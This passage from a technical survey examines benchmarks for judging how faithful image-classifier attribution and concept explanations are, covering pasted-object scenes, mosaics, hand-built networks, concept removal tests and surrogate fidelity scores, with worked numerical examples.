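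The benchmark's 100,000 complex questions make the marking itself debatable. If a question concerns the other objects of the same size as a small brown sphere, the mask could cover just the sphere, or the same-sized objects too, or everything that came up at an intermediate step. Arras and colleagues made a mask for each option from the program that generates the correct answer. But the network doesn't run that program, and we don't know that it goes through the same steps. For Integrated Gradients, mass accuracy was 0.67 with the narrowest mask and 0.87 with the widest of the three. (It can only rise as the mask grows, since each mask contains the previous one.)

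### Objects pasted into scenes

It is easier to show that an object matters more to one network than to another. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every combination of object and scene appears in 1,000 images, so the object does not help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured the accuracy of both with the object or the scene removed.

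| Network | Object in scene | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

The scores above 90% show that the object network can classify without the scene, and the scene network without the object. The scene network has therefore been shown to rely on the background. For an image of a dog in a bedroom, with a mask around the dog, a faithful map should score well for the object network and badly for the scene network.

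Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, compares a network trained to classify objects with one trained to classify scenes. Its model contrast score is the average relevance inside the object for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. A method that outlines the object regardless of the network scores zero. Grad-CAM scored highest among the pixel methods, and TCAV, which measures concept importance, scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM.

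In a second experiment, Yang and Kim varied how useful the dog was to the network by pasting dogs into every image of some scene classes and none of the others. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dogs lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Relevance should shrink as the dog becomes less useful. It did for TCAV and Grad-CAM, but it barely changed for guided backpropagation, where the dog's edges stayed visible.

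Grad-CAM ranks last on CLEVR-XAI but near the top in Yang and Kim's tests. Object size may be part of the reason, because Yang and Kim scaled their objects to between a third and a half of the image, and a coarse map is less of a problem at that size. They also compare averages between networks, so relevance that spills over an object's edge has little effect on the score as long as it responds to the change.

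One of BAM's other scores relies on a weaker assumption. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of an added dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. They counted how often the relevance in that region changed by less than 10%. Most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, gave the region much more relevance with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images.

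But the output can stay the same even when the network uses the dog. Suppose the bamboo that the dog covers contributed 2 to the logit, while the dog's ears contribute 5 and its fur contributes −3. The logit doesn't change, but the positive relevance in the region rises from 2 to 5. Yang and Kim kept only positive relevance, so a correct map would fail their test.

### Mosaics of several classes

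In a mosaic test, the tester arranges four ordinary photographs in a grid, two of the target class and two of other classes, and computes the share of positive relevance that falls on the target images. Arias-Duart and colleagues introduced this measure as the Focus score. It is mass accuracy with the target images as the mask. Because they fill half of the mosaic, random relevance scores about 0.5.

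The mask includes the background of the target photographs, which makes it better than an outline of the object for testing faithfulness. If a network recognises cows by the grass, relevance on the grass in a cow photograph counts as inside the mask. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) lists this as a problem, because the score won't reveal that the network has learned a biased cue.

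Fresz and colleagues also score negative relevance, which should fall on the other images. For a mosaic of tabby cats and sports cars with "tabby" as the target, suppose a method assigns +6 and −1 to the cats and +2 and −3 to the cars. The Focus score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Specificity, the share of the cars' relevance that is negative, is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, no method's average specificity for ResNet-50 reached 0.6. Some methods produce very little negative relevance, so they can have a high Focus score but a specificity near zero.

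Mosaic scores can be read as faithfulness only if evidence for the target class occurs only in the target images. That is plausible for cats and cars. Fresz and colleagues also tested mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike, and the Focus scores were much lower. We should expect this from a faithful map. If the network treats black, white and brown fur as evidence for "Bernese", all four photographs contain evidence, and a score of 0.5 may be correct.

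Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, who gave the network a separate output head for each photograph in the mosaic. Each head receives information only from its own photograph, so any relevance assigned to the other photographs is an error. The design guarantees this by modifying the network, so it does not test explanations of the original one.

None of these mosaic scores depends on where in a photograph the relevance lies. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method marking only a single pixel in a target image gets a perfect score.

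### Networks built by hand

Another way to know what a network uses is to choose its weights by hand. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier without training. Its first layer detects patterns of 3×3 pixels, and later layers combine the detections with AND, OR and NOT, first into concepts of 6×6 pixels and then into classes. Because the researchers set every weight, they can trace the output back to the pixels that caused it. AttributionLab, discussed later, also uses hand-built networks.

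Brandt and colleagues also object that an outline gives every part of an object equal weight, while a classifier that uses only the animal may still rely on its face more than its tail. Their reference explanations give each pixel its own positive or negative value. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad both had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that contributed positively, but only 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, on pixels that contributed negatively.

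Tracing the output back still requires a rule for sharing credit. Brandt and colleagues pass the full influence of an AND to both of its inputs and divide the influence of an OR between its active inputs. If a class requires a wheel AND a handlebar, and both are present, their rule gives each a relevance of 1, which matches the effect of removing either one. Shapley values would give each ½, so that the relevances add up to the output. For an OR with both inputs active, Brandt and colleagues' rule gives each ½, although removing just one changes nothing. These rules are all defensible, so knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine a single correct explanation, and a method that follows a different rule from the benchmark's will lose points.

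### Removing parts in the renderer

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) combine marked parts with a removal test. They designed 50 species of cartoon birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To measure how important the beak is to a network, they render the same scene again without the beak and record how far the logit falls. They repeat this for all five parts and compare the drops in the logit with the relevance inside each part.

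The comparison is a rank correlation $\rho$, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means the same order:

$$\text{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho$$

Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the logit by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the map gives them relevances of 4, 1, 3, 0.5 and 0.2. The two rankings differ only in the order of the wings and the tail, so $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. The relevance of a part is the sum over its pixels, so a map with equal relevance everywhere would rank the parts by size. If removing larger parts also tends to lower the logit more, that map would score above 0.5.

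The reasoning is the same as in pixel removal, but the altered images are much more plausible. The renderer draws whatever is behind the beak, so removing it leaves no grey patch or hole whose shape could reveal the class. Hesse and colleagues also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so the test images are of a kind the networks have seen. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so its training label divides the probability equally among the species that have the remaining parts.

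Like other tests that remove one feature at a time, this one can miss redundant evidence. There are only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate their reference values as if the network processed each part separately, which is generally untrue.

Hesse and colleagues applied this and several other scores to 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Every method was weak at matching the part importances. The methods were better at finding the important areas than at ranking them. They suggest that an attribution map may be too crude a summary of the network.

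### Concepts that are absent or in the wrong place

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each of a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores, which also serve as its explanation. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested the post-hoc version, which takes its concept scores from directions in the activations of an existing network. They used CUB, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 112 concepts such as "white throat".

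Let $\hat{u}_j$ be the score of concept $j$ in an image and $\theta_{jk}$ its weight for class $k$. The concept contributes $\theta_{jk}\hat{u}_j$ to the class's logit, and Aysel and colleagues rank the concepts by this product. The concept existence metric is the share of the top $l$ concepts that are present according to the annotations:

$$\text{CEM}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[\,q_s \in \Lambda\,]$$

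Here $q_s$ is the concept in place $s$ and $\Lambda$ is the set of concepts present in the image. The top concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For a picture of an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

This is a poor result for anyone who takes the list as a description of the bird. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the last layer is linear and $\theta_{jk}\hat{u}_j$ is exactly what each concept score adds to the logit. More likely, the direction named "white throat" responds to something else. The model may also be using the absence of a white throat as evidence, which is correct for a redstart, but the metric would count it as an error. For example, if a white throat has a weight of −2 for the class and the image gives it a score of −1.5, the product is +3.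 Ranking by $\hat{u}_j$ alone gave 84.3%, so the concepts with the highest scores are usually in the picture.

The concept location metric tests where the evidence for a concept comes from. Aysel and colleagues make a heatmap for each concept by weighting the network's last feature maps with the concept's direction. They keep the hottest part of the heatmap and record whether it contains the centre of the correct body part, such as the throat for "white throat".

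| Share of the image kept | Top concept located correctly | Expected if the area were random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column is the share of the image, and the heatmaps hardly improve on it. Even this comparison favours the heatmaps, because birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so an area around the centre would score better than a random one. In one example, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the bird's entire body.

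Aysel and colleagues attribute these failures partly to concepts that occur together. If every nuthatch in the data has grey legs, a network can infer the legs from the rest of the bird. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) cites masking experiments on two other concept models, in which covering either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The audit also found that forcing concept scores to use local evidence doesn't solve the problem when the labels are the same for a whole species, because the network can then infer the other parts' concepts from the bird's head.

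Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not direct measures of how useful an explanation is. That seems right, because a low location score is good evidence that a concept's name is misleading, but a high one wouldn't show that the concept affects the prediction.

### From synthetic scenes to photographs

Yang and Kim accept that a method which does well on pasted objects may still fail on real photographs. They argue that failure is more informative, since a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Grad-CAM's results make this less certain. It failed on CLEVR-XAI, where many targets are small, but locating small targets isn't an easier version of locating the one large object in a typical photograph.

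The rankings also depend on the network. On the same cartoon birds, the order of RISE and Gradient×Input changed between networks, and the methods that work with any network consistently scored better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. The best settings for a method can differ too. Arras and colleagues found that one rule for layer-wise relevance propagation performed very poorly on their scenes, although it had worked well in earlier studies of text.

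Hesse and colleagues added photographic backgrounds and textures to their birds, and their results hardly changed. They explain that the networks learned to ignore these distractions. That is reassuring about visual clutter, but natural images are harder when the background helps to predict the class, as grass does for cows, because training then gives the network no incentive to ignore it.

Results with a known cause are safer to generalise than rankings. Integrated Gradients with a black reference input gives black pixels no relevance, and this follows from its formula, so it holds for photographs as well as rendered scenes. Its second place on CLEVR-XAI, however, depended on a plain grey background, which few photographs have.

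## Scoring concept importance by removing concepts

Aysel and colleagues' metrics measure whether a concept is present in the image and whether its heatmap covers the right place. A network could score well on both for "white throat" even if that concept had no effect on how it classified the bird. Measuring a concept's importance requires changing how strongly the concept is present inside the network and recording how the output changes.

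### TCAV and its random concepts

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, changes the concept only slightly. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The direction $v$ for "striped" at some hidden layer comes from a linear classifier that separates striped images from random ones. Write $g$ for the part of the network after that layer. For an image $x$ with activations $a$, the directional derivative

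$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(a + \epsilon v) - g(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(a) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the "zebra" logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is a set of images of class $k$. If the derivative is positive for 90 zebra photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a direction that barely raises the logit gets a score of 1 if it does so on every image.

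A high TCAV score can also be meaningless. At the last hidden layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. Even a direction learned from two sets of random images gets a score of 1 about half the time.

Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test. They learn the direction many times, each time contrasting the concept images with a different set of random images, and use a t-test to check that the scores differ from those of random concepts, which are learned from random images alone. This filters out directions whose scores vary between repeats. But the repeats all use the same concept images, so they aren't independent. If the striped images also share a warm tint, it affects every repeat, and the test can't separate the network's response to the stripes from its response to the tint.

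### The images that define a concept

The direction depends on the probe dataset, the labelled collection that supplies the examples. Suppose one unit in a hidden layer responds to stripes and another to grass, and the logit for "pyjama" is $g = a_1 - 2a_2$. If the striped examples are mostly fabrics, the learned direction will be close to (1, 0), and the derivative is 1. If they are mostly zebras on grassland, the direction may be closer to (0.7, 0.7), and the derivative is −0.7. The TCAV score for stripes drops from 1 to 0, although the network is the same. Both results could easily pass the significance test because each direction may be consistent across its own repeats.

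In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that different probe datasets gave very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. A classifier that can't separate a concept well will use whatever else distinguishes the concept images from the others, so the concept's name may not describe what the classifier learned.

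### Treating concept activations as inputs

An algorithm can also find the directions without labelled examples, by approximating the activations as $a \approx u_1v_1 + \dots + u_kv_k$, where $u_j$ is the concept activation and $v_j$ the direction. Fel and colleagues show that the methods differ mainly in the constraints they put on this sum. ACE groups the activations into clusters, so each activation gets a single concept. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows several concepts at once but no negative numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to each other.

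The output is then a function of the concept activations, $g(u_1v_1 + \dots + u_kv_k)$, and an attribution method can explain it as if the $u_j$ were pixels. TCAV's directional derivative turns out to be the gradient with respect to $u_j$, which makes it the concept version of a gradient map. Seen this way, the usual removal tests carry over too, and Fel and colleagues define three of them:

- For C-Deletion, the tester sets the concept activations to zero one after another, most important first, and takes the area under the output curve. Lower is better.
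- For C-Insertion, the tester starts with every concept activation at zero and restores them. Higher is better. (The paper's main text says that concepts return in increasing order of importance, but its proof starts with the most important, as in ordinary insertion.)
- C-μFidelity is faithfulness correlation for concepts. The tester sets random groups $S$ of $m$ concepts to zero and correlates their total importance with the fall in the output:

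$$\text{C-}\mu\text{F} = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = m}\Big(\sum_{j \in S} R_j,\; g(u) - g(u_{[u_S = 0]})\Big)$$

In this formula $R_j$ is the importance of concept $j$, and $g(u)$ is short for the output computed from the concept activations.

These tests run the network on the rebuilt activations, which can differ a lot from the real ones. On the last layer of a ResNet-50, the relative error of the NMF reconstruction was 0.57. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, using only images that the original network had classified correctly. A ResNet-34 then recognised only 40% of the images in the class "train". CRAFT's concepts lacked information that the network needed to recognise the rest, and ranking the concepts cannot recover it.

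Fel and colleagues ran the three tests on four blocks of a ResNet-50 with eight ways of computing importance, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. All three scores improved towards the end of the network, perhaps because less of the network remains after a late layer. Concepts then have fewer chances to interact before they reach the output, so importance scores that treat them separately would be more accurate. Some of the trend in C-Deletion could also come from removals doing more damage in later layers, since Fel and colleagues mention no random order for comparison. This explanation is less likely, because more damaging removals should also have made C-Insertion worse, and it improved.

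### Four methods that tie at the last hidden layer

At the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, interactions disappear. If $W$ is the vector of weights for the class, the logit is

$$g(u) = \sum_j \beta_j u_j + b, \qquad \beta_j = v_j \cdot W.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the effect of concept $j$ on the logit per unit of activation. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all rank the concepts by their contributions, $\beta_j u_j$, though RISE's values differ from these by a scale factor and a constant.

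Fel and colleagues prove that these four methods get the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion scores at this layer. At step $n$ of a deletion test, removing the $n$ concepts with the largest contributions gives the lowest logit. Each such set contains the previous one, so a single order is best at every step. The proof uses matroid theory, which describes problems where taking the best available item each time gives the best total. The four methods also get a perfect C-μFidelity of 1.

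Saliency and SmoothGrad both give $\beta_j$, so they can rank a concept first even when it is barely in the image. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the input, gives every concept an importance of zero because the gradient is constant here.

The tie also means we can't use these scores to choose between the four methods at the layer where Fel and colleagues recommend extracting concepts. They stress that the theorem holds only at that layer. It also holds only for logits, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

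### What counts as an absent concept

The theorem depends on the zero as well. Suppose the tester represents an absent concept by some other value $r_j$. Removing concept $j$ then lowers the logit by

$$c_j = \beta_j(u_j - r_j),$$

and the best order ranks the concepts by $c_j$, just as it does for input features in a linear model. With $r_j = 0$ this is the theorem. If $r_j$ is the concept's mean activation $\bar{u}_j$, the best order ranks concepts by their weight times their distance from the mean.

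The table gives an example for one photograph of a Pomeranian, with the means taken over many Pomeranian photographs.

| Concept | Activation $u_j$ | Weight $\beta_j$ | Fall if set to zero | Mean activation | Fall if set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Gradient×Input ranks the face first, then grass, then fur. An order's score is the sum of the outputs after each removal (with $b = 0$), and lower is better. With zero as the replacement value, this order scores 3.5 and starting with grass scores 6.0. With the mean as the replacement value, the face-first order scores 15.8 and the grass-first order scores 15.1, so starting with grass is better.

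Both results are valid. Nearly every Pomeranian photograph shows a face, so the face does little to distinguish this one, while the grass is unusual. If we took the means over all of ImageNet, where Pomeranian faces are rare, the face would rank first again. Setting a concept to its mean therefore also requires specifying which images to average over.

Integrated Gradients and Occlusion would keep their best scores if the metric's reference value and their own both changed to the mean. Fel and colleagues set the reference value to zero for both methods, so the theorem is another case of a method scoring well because it represents absence the same way the metric does.

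If removing a concept means setting its activation to zero, a concept that isn't in the image can't have any importance, because its activation is already zero. Replacing the activation with its mean can give an absent concept importance. Suppose the concept "white throat" has a weight of −2 for the class "American redstart" and a mean activation of 0.3. For a redstart with a black throat, the activation is 0, so relative to the mean, the missing white throat contributes −2 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.6 to the logit. A birdwatcher might well list the missing white throat as a reason for identifying the bird as a redstart.

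Zero is still a reasonable baseline for NMF, where activations can't be negative and zero means that the direction adds nothing to the sum. The case is weaker for PCA, which usually subtracts the mean from the data first. A PCA coefficient of zero then represents the average amount of the concept, so setting a coefficient to zero tests different things with the two methods.

A linear last layer applies the same weights to every combination of activations, even an unusual one. Removing concepts at an earlier layer brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the later layers may receive a combination that no image produces. The tester also has to choose a replacement value again.

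### Relevance against activation

Many researchers treat each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept instead of using a dictionary. The simplest measure of a channel's importance is its activation. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) argue that activation doesn't show whether the network uses the channel. Their method, concept relevance propagation, runs layer-wise relevance propagation backwards from the output and records how much relevance reaches each channel. Propagating only one channel's relevance down to the pixels gives a heatmap for that concept.

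Four channels in a VGG-16 network all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, their activation maps look partly alike, but their relevances differ. Two channels that represent round buttons have positive relevance for "remote control", and one that represents keyboard layouts has negative relevance. On a laptop, the signs are almost reversed. Ranking the channels by activation would miss this difference in relevance.

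To test the effect of a concept, Achtibat and colleagues took a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in four classes. They concluded that the watermark helped the network but didn't decide the classification. The example uses a single image and doesn't include a comparison with 20 randomly chosen channels, so we can't tell how much of the change would have occurred after removing any 20 channels.

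Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues ran a larger test on networks that outline or locate objects in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). For 100 predictions per model, at various layers, they set channels to zero or restored them from zero in order of importance. Each cell of the table gives the removal score, then the restoration score. Higher is better for both.

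| Ranking of the channels | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| Relevance propagation, γ rule | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
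| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

In the removal test, every relevance measure beats both activation measures on all four models. This makes sense for pictures with several objects, because a channel that responds to a horse's rider is active even when the network is outlining the horse. The same holds in the restoration test, except on YOLOv6, where the gradient does worse than mean activation.

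The order among the relevance measures is much less stable. The gradient is the best of them on DeepLabV3+ and the worst on both YOLO models. Gradient×Input isn't in the table, but the ε rule is equivalent to it in certain networks without bias terms. On UNet and DeepLabV3+, the ε rule scores worse than the plain gradient on both tests, although the theorem for the last hidden layer might lead us to expect it to do better everywhere.

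Dreyer and colleagues plot a random order for one UNet layer, but their scores for whole models don't include one. Ranking by activation partly makes up for this, since it reflects what is in the image without using the output. It is also a harder control to beat than a random order when the replacement value is zero, because setting a weakly active channel to zero hardly changes anything.

In one case, Dreyer and colleagues found that YOLOv6 used dog channels to detect frisbees. Setting those channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in images that also contained a dog, and had no significant effect in images without one. The second result probably doesn't rule out general damage to the detector, because the dog channels are probably already close to zero in images without a dog, so setting them to zero would change little whether or not the detector depends on them. A better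 control would be to remove other, equally active channels from the images with dogs. The stronger evidence is that YOLOv6 missed a frisbee after Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of the photograph.

A later test found much smaller gaps. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) ranked concepts by their average importance in a group of similar predictions from the same class. They removed concepts in that order, again by setting them to zero, and measured the change in the logit on 20 ImageNet classes. On VGG-16, relevance propagation with the ε rule scored 12.2 and maximum activation 11.9. On EfficientNet, they scored 7.4 and 6.3, and guided backpropagation scored 6.0. The results don't include a random order, so we can't tell whether 11.9 is close to the best possible score or whether almost any order would score about 12.

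Using a group average may have narrowed the gaps, because the ranking no longer depends on the individual image's content. The networks and the task also differ from those in the detection experiments, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Removing latents from CLIP

CLIP models score how well an image matches a text by embedding both and taking the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from CLIP's last block with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and uses only a few of them for any one image. Theirs had 30,000 directions, called latents, with at most 64 active at a time.

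They measured a latent's importance with the concept version of Gradient×Input:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \approx y - y\,|_{a_j = 0}$$

Here $a_j$ is the latent's activation and $y$ is the matching score. A popular alternative, Logit Lens, compares the latent's own direction with the text, as if no other latent were active. This can fail, for example, when an embedding is made of two perpendicular latents with activations 3 and 1, and the text points along the first. (This example ignores the normalisation step that CLIP applies before computing the embedding.) The matching score is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$. Removing the second latent raises it to 1, so that latent's contribution is −0.05. Logit Lens gives it 0 because its direction is perpendicular to the text's. Gradient×Input gives −0.09, which has the right sign but nearly twice the correct magnitude.

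The removal test used 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and set latents to zero, starting with the most important. The control zeroed latents in random order, choosing only from those active in the image. Without that restriction, ten latents drawn from all 30,000 would include an active one only about once in 50 tries, so zeroing them would hardly change the output, and any ranking that put active latents first would look good by comparison.

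The random order scored 25.7 for deletion, where lower is better, and 10.0 for insertion. All five other rankings, including one based on activation alone, beat it on both scores. Dreyer and colleagues report that Gradient×Input did best overall. This is partly expected, because they derived Gradient×Input as an estimate of the effect of setting a latent to zero, and the test sets latents to zero.

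For these latents, though, choosing between zero and the mean matters less than it did for the Pomeranian's face. Each image activates 64 of the 30,000 latents, so the average latent is active in about 0.2% of images and its mean over a varied collection is close to zero. The mean over a single class can still be far from zero, because a latent for dog faces may be active in most photographs of dogs.

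Another experiment tested a concept's importance by changing the images. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of CLIP for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most important latents for "non-melanoma" responded to red or pink in the background and had 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Accuracy changed in the direction expected from the latents' importance, and this test doesn't depend on a replacement value inside the network. The size of the change is harder to compare with the latents' relevance, because even a small shift in the classifier's output can change the answer for many images near the decision boundary.

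### Comparing one dictionary with another

The removal tests so far compare different rankings of the same concepts. Bhusal and colleagues use them to compare different sets of concepts, which is harder to interpret. Their method, FACE, is NMF with an added penalty that keeps the predictions from the rebuilt activations close to the original ones:

$$\min_{U, V \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(g(A)\,\Vert\, g(UV^\top)\big)$$

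The rows of $A$ are the activations of many images, $U$ holds their concept activations, and $V$ holds the directions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the second set of class probabilities is from the first, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, using 25 concepts for each. Their deletion score is the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better, the reverse of Fel and colleagues' convention. Insertion starts from what they call a blank representation, which suggests that absent concepts are set to zero. They don't compare the methods with a random ordering of concepts. The table gives their results for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, including the Gini index, which is higher when a few concepts account for most of the importance.

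| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.537 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.895 |

FACE also had the best deletion and insertion scores with a second network and on two other image collections. The FACE paper presents this as evidence that the method's concepts are more faithful.

Concentrated importance may be another reason, since the deletion scores put the three methods in the same order as the Gini index in all six combinations of network and image collection. When most of the importance sits in one concept, accuracy collapses as soon as that concept is removed, whether or not it is a sensible unit. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a single concept that rebuilt the whole activation would get nearly perfect scores on both tests, even though it would not show which parts of the activation the network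 used. FACE's concepts may well be better, but these scores can't separate better concepts from more concentrated importance. Testing a random removal order within each dictionary would at least show how much of the score comes from the ranking.

Poor reconstruction also raises the deletion score but limits the insertion score. If CRAFT's reconstruction of the "train" images starts at 40% accuracy, the area over its deletion curve is large before the tester removes any concepts, and its insertion curve can't end above 40%. Poor reconstruction therefore can't explain FACE's better deletion score, but it could explain part of FACE's lead on insertion, since FACE's penalty is designed to preserve the predictions.

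Scores on different image collections aren't comparable either. FACE's deletion score with the ResNet-34 was only 0.635 on CelebA, a collection of faces that Bhusal and colleagues sorted into four classes, such as "gray hair". They suggest that the score is low because the network needs fewer features to tell four classes apart. It may also be low because some answers stay correct even after all the concepts are removed. If a blank representation is all zeros, the network then gives every image the same answer, which is right for a quarter of the images when the four classes are equally common.

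For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept is the hair, while FACE's is facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on the face. That is plausible, since older people tend to have both grey hair and wrinkles, but the deletion scores only measure the effect of removing each method's own version of a concept. Recolouring the hair in the photographs, much as Dreyer and colleagues added red to the skin lesions, would test the claim without using either method's concept dictionary.

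## Scoring concepts by how well they reproduce the output

The deletion tests in the previous section change a layer's activations. The alternative is to leave the activations unchanged, use a surrogate model to predict the network's output from the concepts, and compare that prediction with the actual output. Researchers have used three main surrogates, which differ in how much of the prediction's accuracy comes from the surrogate rather than the concepts.

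### ConceptSHAP: can a trained network recover the answer?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts contains enough information to make the network's predictions. They train a small network $g$ to turn the concept activations back into the layer's full activations, and the original network's remaining layers then name a class. The completeness score is

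$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \text{acc}(g) - a_r}{\text{acc}(f) - a_r},$$

where $\text{acc}(g)$ is the accuracy when the prediction has to pass through the concepts, $\text{acc}(f)$ is the network's usual accuracy and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a classifier of 50 animals is 90% accurate and falls to 80% when it has only the concepts, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.89.

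Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, predicting the output from all but one of them is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0 until the set includes every concept, and then it is 1. Their importance measure, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness among the concepts.

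A concept's ConceptSHAP value needn't match its effect on the output. For a classifier of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97, two of which represented negative phrases. When they added typical phrases of the first negative concept to the test reviews, the average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases of the second lowered it only to 0.364, even though that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value (0.306, against 0.280 for the first). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first misses.

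Completeness also uses the true labels instead of the network's predictions. If the network and the surrogate are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images, completeness is a perfect 1 even though their predictions differ on 20% of the images.

### ICE: rebuilding the activations

ICE comes from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. It needs no trained mapping, because the concept dictionary already gives an approximation of the activations, $u_1v_1 + \dots + u_kv_k$. The tester runs the rest of the network on this approximation to get an output $\hat f(x)$. One score is the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same. The other is the relative error of the true class's logit:

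$$\text{Fid}_r = \frac{\sum_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)|}{\sum_x |f(x)|}$$

The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If two images have logits of 10 and 6 and the rebuilt activations give 9 and 6.6, the error is 1.6/16, or 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts per class on two ResNet-50 networks. PCA reproduced the outputs best, NMF came close and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by only 2–5% for PCA and NMF. However, the test allowed only the top five classes as candidates, which makes agreement easier.

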